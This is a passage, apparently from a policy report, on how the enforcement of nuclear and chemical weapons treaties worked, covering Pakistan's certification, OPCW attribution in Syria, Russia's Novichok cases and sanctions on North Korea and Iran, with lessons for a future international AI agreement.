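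Some senators then wanted to end aid unless the president certified that Pakistan neither had a nuclear explosive device nor was developing one. Reagan could hardly have signed such a certification, and his administration backed a milder condition, the Pressler Amendment of 1985. It barred aid and arms sales unless the president certified each year that Pakistan did not "possess" a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one.

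Much then depended on the meaning of "possess". A country with enriched uranium, a tested design and machined parts might not possess a device if nobody had assembled the parts. In March 1987 Zia told *Time* that Pakistan could build a bomb whenever it wished. That summer American customs agents arrested a Pakistani-born Canadian who was trying to buy special steel for centrifuges. Another law, the Solarz Amendment, required the United States to cut off aid over such smuggling. In January 1988 Reagan invoked it and waived the penalty at the same time. He had signed the annual certificate a month earlier and signed another in 1988. George Bush signed one in October 1989.

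Officials who challenged the certificates could get into trouble. Richard Barlow, a government analyst, told a House subcommittee in 1987 about other illegal purchases. Two years later, after he complained that colleagues were misleading Congress about whether Pakistan's F-16s could carry nuclear weapons, the Pentagon moved to dismiss him but denied that this was a reprisal.

In October 1990 Bush did not sign the certificate, and aid stopped. The main reason was probably the usual explanation, that Washington no longer needed Pakistan once the last Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in February 1989. But Bush had signed the 1989 certificate eight months after that withdrawal, and the evidence against Pakistan had since grown stronger. During a crisis with India in 1990, American analysts concluded that Pakistan had made the cores for nuclear weapons, and even a narrow reading of "possess"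 became hard to defend.

Pakistan escaped a lasting penalty for more than a decade after the United States detected its enrichment programme. In 1990 the United States cut off hundreds of millions of dollars a year in aid and held back F-16s that Pakistan had already paid for. This may have had some effect, because Pakistan reportedly stopped making weapons-grade uranium for several years in the 1990s. But Pakistan kept what it already had, and in May 1998 it tested nuclear weapons, two weeks after India did.

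### Reasons for keeping quiet

In these cases, governments most often played down evidence because they wanted something else more. Leslie Gelb, a senior State Department official, wrote in 1978 that American aid should in theory give Washington great influence over Israel's nuclear programme. It did not, he explained, because Israel had strong support in American politics, the programme was secret, and a Middle East peace settlement took priority. Iklé had predicted much the same in 1961. Governments may also play down evidence against a large trading partner because they fear economic retaliation.

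Officials may also want to protect their sources, as in the invented data centre case. This motive explains some silences about the Soviet germ weapons programme better than it explains Vela, since everyone knew the Vela satellites watched for nuclear tests. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that governments share more intelligence about violations with international bodies that can keep it secret. Such sharing helps inspectors, but an accusation based on secret evidence is harder to prove to everyone else.

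Politicians may fear that finding a violation will oblige them to act. Senator Malcolm Wallop developed this point from Iklé in an article that William Clark sent to Reagan in 1983, reproduced in the Reagan Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983). Wallop argued that a leader who announces a violation must then propose a policy to make up for it. He added that many politicians had staked their reputations on arms control agreements and would suffer if the public came to see the agreements as failures. Wallop distrusted arms control and was writing about the Soviet Union, but his argument fits Carter and the test ban reasonably well.

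In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Carnegie and Carson give a less cynical explanation, arguing that publicising a violation can lead other states to cheat. The violator's neighbours may want the same weapon for protection, and more distant states may conclude that the rule is weaker than they thought. For example, four governments might keep to a treaty until they know of one, two, three and four violators respectively. If someone exposes a fifth government as a violator and nobody punishes it, the first of the four starts to cheat. When that becomes known, the second follows, and eventually all five are cheating. Prompt punishment might have stopped this at the start. An enforcer that cannot or will not punish therefore has a reason to keep the violation secret, even if it wants the treaty to survive.

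They set out this reasoning in a formal model and test it against declassified records of how American leaders handled intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes. Public statements would be of little use, because a government hiding a violation will not say so. Private papers can show whether officials worried about other countries' reactions and whether that worry affected what they disclosed. The test is sensible, but it has difficulty separating motives that lead to the same advice, as when an official favours silence to protect both the treaty and an ally.

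The Vela papers give the theory partial support. A Soviet nuclear official told American diplomats that the Non-Proliferation Treaty could be seriously damaged if countries other than South Africa turned out to be involved. But in a memorandum published by Burr and Cohen, Smith argued that doing nothing about the flash could make it harder to deter Pakistan and India. On the day of the flash, when officials mainly suspected South Africa, one of Smith's aides wrote that American policy called for a strongly negative official reaction. He does not seem to have feared encouraging other countries. That fear may have mattered more once the suspect was an ally that nobody wanted to punish.

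Secrecy is also hard to maintain. News of the flash leaked within five weeks, and the violator always knows what it did and that nobody punished it. In the earlier model, silence may keep other states from lowering their estimate of the probability of a response, but it leads the violator to lower its own.

### Private pressure on South Korea and Taiwan

Governments that stay silent in public sometimes act in private. In the 1970s the United States stopped two allies from going much further towards a bomb, largely by private means. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, reportedly told his scientists to build nuclear bombs by 1977, according to a secret report to Henry Kissinger mentioned in the National Security Archive's *Engaging North Korea*. South Korea was trying to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials pressed France and South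 Korea to cancel the sale, held up financing for a South Korean power reactor and warned Seoul that its whole relationship with the United States was at risk. South Korea dropped the purchase early in 1976.

Taiwan had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, but its scientists were working on plutonium extraction. After American protests in 1976, its government promised to stop, and the following year Washington made it dismantle facilities and shut down a research reactor for a time. A public accusation might have made these concessions harder to get. Without one, neither Taiwan nor South Korea had to admit to its people that it had wanted a bomb or had given in to foreigners, and China and North Korea had no public excuse to respond.

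These successes depended on a threat that both allies could believe. South Korea relied on American troops and Taiwan on American arms, and each was still some years from a weapon. Zia also faced private demands, but he could see that Washington needed him more than it feared his bomb. The pressure on South Korea and Taiwan did not settle the matter permanently. Taiwan resumed suspicious work, and the United States had the reactor closed for good in 1988 after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000. Private pressure is therefore a reasonable alternative to public accusation if the government applying it is prepared to carry out a threat.

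### Penalties that apply automatically

Congress did not trust presidents to punish friendly countries, so it passed nuclear laws that required a penalty for a violation. But someone still has to find that a violation has occurred, and an official who dislikes the penalty can avoid making that finding. The response probability r is therefore the chance that officials make a finding, f, multiplied by the chance that a penalty follows the finding, s.

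As an invented example, suppose officials who are free to choose their response acknowledge 80 per cent of the violations they detect (f = 0.8) and punish half of those (s = 0.5). Then r is 0.4. If a new law makes the penalty certain, s rises to 1, but officials may now acknowledge only 30 per cent of violations, and r falls to 0.3. The law helps only if f stays above 0.4. A waiver can keep f up by letting officials acknowledge a violation without having to impose the penalty, but it also lowers s, as it did when Reagan waived the penalty for smuggling.

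The two American laws also differed in what happened if the government said nothing. The Glenn Amendment imposed penalties only if the government concluded that a country had set off a nuclear explosion, so an inconclusive scientific report was enough to protect Israel. The Pressler Amendment stopped aid unless the president signed a statement, so he could not just leave the question open. Reagan and Bush kept aid going for five years by reading the statement narrowly. But that reading became less believable as Pakistan's programme advanced, and when Bush would no longer sign, aid stopped without anyone having to accuse Pakistan.

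An AI agreement could likewise make access to advanced chips depend on a regular certificate of compliance. The Pakistani case suggests that the certificate should cover the early steps towards a forbidden system as well as the finished product, because the word "possess" applied only once Pakistan had its bomb. It also suggests that whoever signs the certificate should not be responsible for relations with the country concerned.

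## Chemical weapons: finding the culprit and imposing penalties

In the Vela and Pakistani cases, the officials who had to judge whether a violation had occurred worked for a president who would rather not find one. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, has partly separated judging violations from deciding on penalties. Since 2019 a team on its staff has investigated who carried out chemical attacks in Syria. It blamed the Syrian air force while Russia was protecting the Syrian government in the UN Security Council. Governments still decided on penalties, and they imposed few severe ones.

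### What the OPCW can do

The OPCW oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and bans states from making, keeping or using chemical weapons. Almost every country has joined. All parties belong to the Conference of the States Parties, which normally meets once a year, and 41 of them sit on an Executive Council that handles business between meetings. The inspectors are part of a permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat.

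A party that suspects another of a violation can start by asking for an explanation. The treaty's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives the suspected state ten days to reply. If the reply is inadequate, the party can ask the Executive Council to demand a better one, with help from a group of experts, and can then request a special session of the Council or the Conference.

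Challenge inspection is much more forceful. Any party may demand an inspection of any place in another party's territory. The inspected state must let the inspectors in, sometimes with as little as 12 hours' notice, although it may shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of all its members, or 31, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The suspected state may not vote.

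No party has ever requested a challenge inspection. The United States accused Iran of violating the Convention for years without asking for one. To request one, the accuser has to reveal some of what it knows, and if the inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim innocence. The suspect may also demand an inspection in return. After almost thirty years without a request, the first one would also look like a very serious accusation. Some draft AI agreements borrow from the Convention, but governments may not use a right of inspection just because they have it.

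*Article XII Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance* sets out the penalties. If the Executive Council asks a state to correct a problem and the state misses the deadline, the Conference may suspend the state's rights under the Convention until it complies. When a violation could seriously damage the Convention's purpose, the Conference may recommend collective measures, such as trade restrictions, but each government decides whether to adopt them. The Conference must bring especially grave cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

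Only the Security Council can oblige all states to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto that decision. The heaviest penalty the OPCW can impose by itself is therefore to take away a member's votes and offices in the organization, which is a very small C in the simple model.

### Ghouta and the red line

In August 2012, during the Syrian civil war, President Obama called the use of chemical weapons a "red line" that would change his thinking about American intervention. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, a group of opposition-held suburbs outside Damascus. The American government estimated that 1,429 people died, though other counts were much lower. UN inspectors, who were already in Damascus to investigate earlier reports of chemical attacks, confirmed within four weeks that the rockets had contained sarin. Their mandate did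 not allow them to say who had fired them.

Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it was a party to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war. Obama prepared air strikes. The British parliament voted against taking part, and Obama then asked Congress for approval, which it seemed likely to refuse. Before Congress could vote, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. According to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026), Syria joined the Convention on 14 September to avert the threatened strikes, under pressure from both Washington and Moscow.

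The Security Council made the deal binding two weeks later. It threatened measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and force, if Syria did not comply. But the Council would have to vote again to impose those measures, and Russia, Syria's ally, could veto them. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to design sanctions that would escape the veto, but the Syrian resolution had no such provision.

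Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by June 2014 ships had taken the last of the declared stock out of the country for destruction. The OPCW later verified that Syria had destroyed all 27 of its declared production facilities. The threat of American air strikes, passed on by the ally that the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, most depended on, removed a large arsenal in under a year. The strikes themselves would have left most of the chemicals in place. Many critics regard the episode as a failure of American credibility because Obama threatened force and did not use it, but that is too harsh a judgement of the immediate result. The deal failed later, because Assad hid part of the programme and his forces soon turned to a chemical that they had not needed to declare.

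### The joint investigation and the Russian vetoes

That chemical was chlorine. Factories and waterworks use it every day, so states may keep it, but the Convention bans its use as a weapon. In April 2014, reports began to emerge that helicopters were dropping cylinders of chlorine on opposition areas. The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission, which confirmed that September that someone had used chlorine repeatedly. Like the UN inspectors at Ghouta, the mission could not name the culprit, although only the government's side had helicopters.

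In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team from the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In 2016 it blamed Syrian forces for three chlorine attacks and the armed group Islamic State for an attack with mustard agent. The United States, Britain and France then proposed sanctions on Syria, which Russia and China vetoed in February 2017. The Council now had much better grounds for a penalty, but Russia's interests in Syria had not changed.

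On 4 April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than eighty people. The joint investigators were due to report on it in late October, shortly before their mandate expired. Russia vetoed an extension of the mandate two days before the report came out. The report blamed the Syrian government. In mid-November Russia vetoed two more extensions, the second for only thirty days, and the investigation then closed.

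Russia complained that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had relied on evidence from Assad's opponents. The first complaint was accurate, and a visit might have helped, but closing the investigation did not supply the missing evidence. Russia could already veto any sanctions, so the new vetoes were useful to it mainly for preventing further findings. The American presidents who avoided a finding about Israel or Pakistan only had to manage their own officials, while Russia could shut down an international inquiry.

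### The air strikes of 2017 and 2018

President Trump responded to the attack on Khan Shaykhun without waiting for the investigators. Three days after the attack, American ships fired 59 cruise missiles at Shayrat, the air base that the US government believed the aircraft had come from. On 7 April 2018 chlorine killed 43 people in Douma, another suburb of Damascus. A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme.

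The legal case for the strikes was weak, since the Security Council had not authorised them and they were not self-defence. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three governments should have demanded a challenge inspection instead, and questions their choice of the research centre at Barzah as a target. OPCW inspectors had visited the centre five months before the missiles destroyed it and had reported no prohibited activity. A challenge inspection would have been lawful and might have produced evidence, but it would not have been a penalty. Assad's government might also have refused to admit the inspectors, and the decision on any penalty would then have gone back to the Security Council.

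The strikes are the response most likely to have affected Syrian behaviour after 2013. International investigators have confirmed no sarin attack after Khan Shaykhun. Chlorine attacks continued until Douma and then almost stopped. The United States accused Syria of one more, in May 2019, which the OPCW has not confirmed. Missile strikes within a week of an attack are also much closer to what Iklé had in mind than a resolution years later.

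But Assad was also winning the war. The rebels in Douma surrendered the day after the attack, and with the capital secure, his army had less use for gas. The first round of strikes did not deter further chlorine attacks. It may have persuaded Assad's commanders that sarin was too risky but chlorine was not, which would be a limited success.

### The vote of June 2018

After the joint investigation closed, supporters of attribution turned to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. Britain led the effort, partly because of a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. At a special session of the OPCW's Conference on 27 June 2018, 82 states voted for the proposal and 24 voted against it, exceeding the required two-thirds majority. The opponents included Russia, Syria, Iran and China.

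The decision instructed the Technical Secretariat to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. It covered cases in which the OPCW's fact-finders had concluded that an attack had occurred or had likely occurred, and on which the joint investigators had not reported. If another state asked, the Secretariat could also help it identify those responsible for a chemical attack on its territory.

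Russia and Syria argued that the Convention gave the Secretariat no power to name culprits. In their view, the vote amended the treaty without following the amendment procedure, which lets a single party block a change. They also held that only the Security Council could decide who was responsible for a chemical attack and what should follow, and that the vote would turn a technical body into a political one. Syria refused to recognise the new team or admit it to the country.

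Supporters replied that the Convention makes the Conference responsible for overseeing the treaty and reviewing compliance, which is difficult if nobody may ask who used the weapons. They also pointed out that the new team would only establish facts. When it published the team's fifth report, the OPCW (2026) repeated that the team is not a court and cannot make a final finding that a state has broken the Convention. The parties make that judgement, and the Security Council keeps all its powers over sanctions and force.

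The supporters have the stronger argument, although they draw a fine distinction. Once the team concludes that a Syrian military helicopter dropped chlorine on a town, it is close to concluding that Syria violated the treaty. The argument that attribution belonged to the Security Council was also weaker because Russia had just used its veto to end the Council's own investigation.

### How the investigators traced an attack

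The Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. It cannot compel anyone to give evidence. Its standard of proof is "reasonable grounds" to believe, which is common in international inquiries and lower than the standard in a criminal trial. Its fifth report, about a chlorine attack on the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, shows how it works.

Syrian and Russian officials had often suggested that rebels staged such attacks, so the team examined whether someone could have planted the yellow gas cylinder that the OPCW had obtained from Kafr Zeita. The remains of its brass valve looked red-brown in photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack. Chlorine gas produces this colour by stripping zinc from brass, and corrosion covers it within a couple of weeks. The team also knew of no other attack with that type of cylinder since 2014, so the cylinder could not have been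 left over from an earlier attack. Faking the chemical traces would have taken a team of skilled chemists.

The next problem was how the cylinder had arrived. An expert on impacts calculated from the damage that it had hit the ground at about 120 metres per second, within 20 degrees of vertical. No building or hillside nearby was high enough for that. Another expert ran more than 40,000 simulations of falls from aircraft, and only three kinds of drop matched the damage:

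- a slow helicopter above 800 metres
- a fast helicopter above 550 metres
- an aeroplane no higher than 150 metres

The terrain would have forced the aeroplane onto a flight path that none of the witnesses described, and twenty of them had seen or heard a helicopter.

The rebels had no helicopters or other crewed aircraft. The investigators considered 13 air bases within range, ruled out those the rebels held and one too near the front line, and used satellite images to find the bases that housed the right type of helicopter. Witnesses and former pilots helped them narrow the choice to Hama. The investigators concluded that the helicopter belonged to the Syrian air force and was under the control of the Tiger Forces, a Syrian army unit. They could not establish who gave the order.

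This is careful work, and it took a long time, as the dates of the five reports show.

| Report | Attack | Chemical | Whom the team blamed | Time since the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, three attacks in March 2017 | Sarin twice, chlorine once | Syrian air force | 3 years |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | 3 years 2 months |
| January 2023 | Douma, April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | 4 years 9 months |
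| February 2024 | Marea, September 2015 | Mustard agent | Islamic State | 8 years 5 months |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | 9 years 3 months |

The team chose severe cases with good evidence, so the attacks vary in size. According to Al-Bab (2020), the three attacks on Ltamenah affected at least 16, 30 and 60 people, and in one, the chlorine cylinder broke through a hospital roof. At Saraqib the gas affected at least 12 people, according to Global Issues' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian military helicopter deployed chemical weapon* (2021). The first report traced one of the Ltamenah sarin attacks to Shayrat, which American missiles hit eight days after the attack.

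Douma was the most disputed case. Two former OPCW inspectors objected to the earlier fact-finding report, and leaked documents showed that one of them thought someone had probably placed the cylinders by hand. The OPCW replied that the two men had not seen all the evidence, much of which arrived after they stopped working on the case. The identification team later examined and rejected the theory that the attack was staged. Assad's government could have strengthened its case by opening sites and files, but it gave the team no concrete information despite repeated requests.

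### Three years of demands and penalties

In July 2020 the Executive Council responded to the first report by voting 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, to give Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons it used at Ltamenah, declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and resolve the gaps in its original 2013 declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, stand for the Executive Council and hold office in the OPCW. Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) notes that this was the first time the Conference had punished a member in this way.

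The suspension was a mild penalty. According to Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents. Assad had never had much influence in The Hague, and Russia continued to speak for him there. The suspension mattered more as a public judgement by 87 governments than for its practical effect on Syria.

In November 2023 the Conference went further and recommended that states stop certain chemicals, equipment and technology from reaching Syria. The OPCW (2023) said this was the first time it had used its power to recommend collective measures. The Conference also asked governments to help with criminal investigations. The United States and the European Union had already sanctioned Syria for years over the war as a whole, so the new measures added little pressure. Governments that traded with Assad could ignore a recommendation.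 While Assad remained in power, Syria completed none of the three steps that the OPCW had demanded in 2020.

### Syria since Assad

Assad fled on 8 December 2024, after a rebel offensive led by Ahmed al-Sharaa, who became president. The new government inherited Syria's obligations under the Convention. In February 2025 the OPCW's director-general visited Damascus, and al-Sharaa promised inspectors full access. The OPCW resumed visits the next month. In September 2025 Syrian officials gave the identification team documents for the first time.

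Assad's government had declared 26 sites, but OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that more than 100 others may have had some part in the programme. By May 2026, inspectors had visited over 20 of these, found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and received boxes of records from Syrian officials. However, the OPCW withdrew its staff for some weeks in the spring of 2026 because of fighting in the region, and the Syrian army is investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo.

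On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, although Syria had not completed all three steps from 2020, as the 2021 decision required. Abdulghany points out that 19 of the 26 problems the OPCW had identified in Syria's declaration were still open at the end of June. In November 2025 the parties had allowed the Executive Council to restore the rights on the basis of progress rather than completion. They added, in OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), that the decision "does not create any precedent for the future".

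They were probably right to bend the rule. The new leaders had overthrown the government that used the weapons, and finding all of that government's stockpiles could take years. American policy on Iraq in the 1990s had shown the danger of keeping a penalty in place even if the state cooperates. But the next state to lose its rights may ask for the same flexibility with a weaker case.

Destruction has begun. The new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told the Conference in November that inspectors had found 42 aerial bombs in May and verified their destruction in August. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that this was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026) reports that a Syrian minister at the same meeting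 announced the destruction of a first chemical missile and called it a historic turning point. Inspectors had found more suspicious equipment early in November, so the full extent of the programme is still unknown.

### How long the response took

The detection date for Syria's violations of the Convention is unusually clear. Reports of chlorine attacks began in April 2014, six months after the treaty took effect for Syria, and the OPCW's fact-finders confirmed them by September. The joint investigators officially found Syrian forces responsible in August 2016. For more than a year, no international body had permission to name a culprit, and the delay had little to do with doubt about who it was.

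The strike on Shayrat in April 2017 was the first response that hurt Assad, and it came three years after the first reports. The OPCW took seven years to impose a penalty and more than nine to recommend trade restrictions. Both the strikes and the OPCW's measures were punitive. A restorative measure made no sense because it would have meant using chemical weapons against Syrian troops, which nobody wanted to do.

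Syria began to return to compliance only after a rebel army overthrew its government, almost eleven years after the first chlorine attacks, and it still does not fully comply. The rebels were not enforcing the Convention, so the case resembles Russia's 1992 admission about biological weapons, which also came after a change of regime. The disarmament of 2013 and 2014 is a partial exception, because it followed within weeks of a threat of force.

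### Russia: Salisbury, Navalny and Ukraine

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed in Salisbury with his daughter. British scientists identified the poison as Novichok, a type of nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union. On 12 March Prime Minister Theresa May told parliament that Russia was "highly likely" to be responsible and gave Moscow until the end of the next day to explain. Russia denied involvement and complained that Britain should have used the clarification procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have given it ten days to answer.

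Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats within days, and expulsions by its allies brought the total above 150. This was much faster than any response in Syria, because Britain identified the culprit itself and most of its allies trusted its finding. OPCW laboratories confirmed the identity of the poison in April but did not name a culprit. In July a British woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the attack on Skripal.

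Expulsions disrupt spying but do little harm to a large country. The allies were more cautious where their own money was involved. Germany expelled four Russians and in the same week issued a permit for Nord Stream 2, a pipeline to bring it more Russian gas. American law requires sanctions once the government finds that a country has used chemical weapons, and a second, harsher round three months later unless the country meets certain conditions. Washington imposed the first round in August 2018 and the second a year later, about nine months late. As in the cases of Israel and Pakistan, a supposedly automatic penalty depended on officials who were slow to impose it.

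If the response was meant to stop Russia from using such poisons, it failed. In August 2020 the opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight in Siberia, and laboratories in several countries found a Novichok agent in his samples. Western governments imposed more sanctions, mostly on individual officials. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states used the clarification procedure that Russia had recommended in 2018. The procedure required Russia to reply within ten days but could not ensure a useful answer, and Russia met the deadline with a denial and a list of its own questions.

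The next accusations came from the war in Ukraine. In May 2024 the United States found that Russian forces had used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and had also used tear gas as a weapon. The Convention lets police use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare. At Ukraine's request, OPCW experts analysed samples from the front and found tear gas, but they did not say who had used it. Russia denies the charges. In July 2026 it told the Executive Council that Ukrainian troops had used chloropicrin munitions that January and April, according to Vesti's *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия* (2026).

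Russia has faced some consequences inside the OPCW. In November 2023 it failed for the first time to win a seat on the Executive Council. It failed again in each of the next three years, most recently on 24 November 2026, when it received 46 votes and lost to Poland and Estonia (UNN, *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО*, 2026). According to Vesti, Russia's representative objected that countries with shared military and political interests now held more than a third of the seats. These were ordinary elections, not a formal sanction, and Russia still votes in the Conference. It has shown no sign of changing its conduct to win the seat back.

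### What attribution added

The identification team considerably raised f, the chance in the earlier model of an official finding against Syria. The finding no longer depended on governments that might prefer silence or on a Security Council that Russia could block. It also gave the Executive Council a basis for its demands in 2020. Syria rejected them, which led to the first suspension in the treaty's history. Governments that wanted to avoid taking sides could no longer say that nobody knew who had used the gas, although 34 of them still abstained in 2021.

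But s, the chance that a penalty would follow, stayed low, and so did the severity of any penalty. The air strikes were the only responses after 2013 that may have changed Syrian behaviour, and they came before the team existed and relied on American, British and French intelligence. The team's work may be more useful for criminal trials, because the team passes its evidence to a UN body that prepares cases against individuals. Officers who expect their government to survive a vote in The Hague may still fear being prosecuted a decade later.

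The treatment of Russia also shows how much the response depends on the violator's power. The 2018 decision singled out Syria for investigation, while investigators look into an attack elsewhere only if the state where it happened asks for help. The Conference has never suspended Russia's rights, and nobody seriously considered bombing a Russian air base over Salisbury. An AI agreement could use independent investigators who don't need the Security Council's permission, which would make violations harder to deny. But if the United States or China broke the agreement, it could expect to be treated more like Russia than like Syria.

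## Sanctions and force against North Korea and Iran

North Korea and Iran faced far heavier penalties than Syria, which was protected by Security Council vetoes. The UN banned most of North Korea's exports, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants. Both targets were much weaker than the countries punishing them, which should have made enforcement easier than against a major power.

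North Korea and Iran had both joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's 35-member board can report a violation to the Security Council. The board cannot punish anyone itself, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing dual-use technologies*.

### North Korea's undeclared plutonium

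North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but admitted inspectors only in 1992. It told them it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from reactor fuel in 1990, far less than the several kilograms needed for a bomb. The inspectors checked this by taking samples at the Yongbyon nuclear centre. Some of the plutonium in used fuel slowly decays into americium. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again, so the amount present shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to several separations between 1989 and 1991. North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it had declared, but nobody could tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

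In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it gave the required three months' notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's board found North Korea in violation and reported it to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider leaving but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal the day before it was due to take effect.

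The following spring North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about past plutonium production. The fuel contained enough plutonium for about five bombs. The Clinton administration proposed UN sanctions and studied an attack on Yongbyon, while North Korea warned that it would treat sanctions as an act of war. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang and came back with an offer to freeze the programme.

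Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea shut down its reactor and separation plant while inspectors monitored them. In return, the United States promised fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material. The agreement let North Korea wait years before accounting for the plutonium it had already produced. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, said sanctions played an important part in North Korea's decision. Since the UN had not imposed any, he presumably meant the threat of them.

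Critics complained that Washington was rewarding a violator for stopping, and such rewards may well encourage others. But the freeze kept Yongbyon shut for eight years, and American commanders expected a war to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties.

### Withdrawal and the first test

During the freeze, North Korea secretly bought uranium enrichment technology from a Pakistani network. American officials confronted North Korea in October 2002, and the United States and its partners soon stopped the oil deliveries. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the treaty in January 2003 and restarted the reactor. It tested a nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions five days later, fourteen years after the inspectors had found the undeclared plutonium.

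Stopping the oil was a quick response to a real violation, but it probably made things worse. The enrichment programme still needed years of work, whereas the fuel at Yongbyon could supply plutonium within months. By suspending its side of the agreement, the United States gave North Korea a reason to abandon the part of it that was still working. A restorative measure can therefore hurt the injured party if the violator has broken only part of an agreement.

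### Why sanctions did not disarm North Korea

The first UN sanctions on North Korea covered weapons and luxury goods. They became severe only in 2016 and 2017, when the Security Council banned exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and limited oil imports. China, which buys most of North Korea's exports, enforced the sanctions strictly at first, and those exports fell by almost 90% in 2018. The sanctions evidently hurt, because at a summit in Hanoi in 2019 Kim Jong Un offered to close the Yongbyon nuclear complex if Trump lifted most of them, but Trump refused.

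By then North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests, and its leaders saw the weapons as protection against being overthrown. They had watched the United States invade Iraq and help bring down Muammar Gaddafi in Libya, eight years after he gave up his nuclear programme. A senior North Korean diplomat told the UN in September 2026 that the weapons protected the country from outside aggression, according to Yonhap's *Senior NK diplomat says nuclear status can never be reversed* (2026). A government that thinks its survival depends on a weapon will accept heavy economic damage to keep it, especially if most of the damage falls on ordinary people who cannot vote.

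The countries punishing North Korea also held back. China feared North Korea's collapse more than its nuclear weapons, so it never cut off all the oil. South Korea and the United States had to consider the North Korean artillery within range of Seoul. This self-deterrence protected North Korea even though its economy was tiny.

Enforcement has weakened since. In 2022 Russia and China vetoed further sanctions, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the existing ones. Eleven countries set up their own monitoring team. In September 2026 North Korea's foreign minister said the country remained "unchanged in its will to keep nuclear weapons forever" (Hou, *North Korea slams 'unrealistic' calls for denuclearization by US, ROK, Japan*, 2026). The next month, eleven countries and the European Union called for continued enforcement, and North Korea replied that sanctions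 would not work (Yonhap, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026).

### Iran and the 2015 deal

An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and inspectors then confirmed violations. Britain, France and Germany tried to negotiate an end to enrichment before the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December and added to them until 2010. Iran kept adding centrifuges, going from a few hundred to about 19,000. In 2012 the United States and the European Union went much further by restricting Iran's oil sales and banking, and its oil exports roughly halved.

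The next year Iranians elected a president, Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get the sanctions lifted. In 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium, ran far fewer centrifuges and accepted much closer inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions. Sanctions probably helped bring about the deal, but both sides compromised. The Security Council had demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether, and the deal let it continue on a smaller scale.

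### How snapback worked

The countries that lifted sanctions wanted to be able to restore them if Iran cheated. Russia or China could normally have vetoed new sanctions, so the snapback rule reversed the question that the Security Council voted on. Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Will the Iran Plan of Action “snapback” provision have a wider impact*, reproduce the text, which worked as follows:

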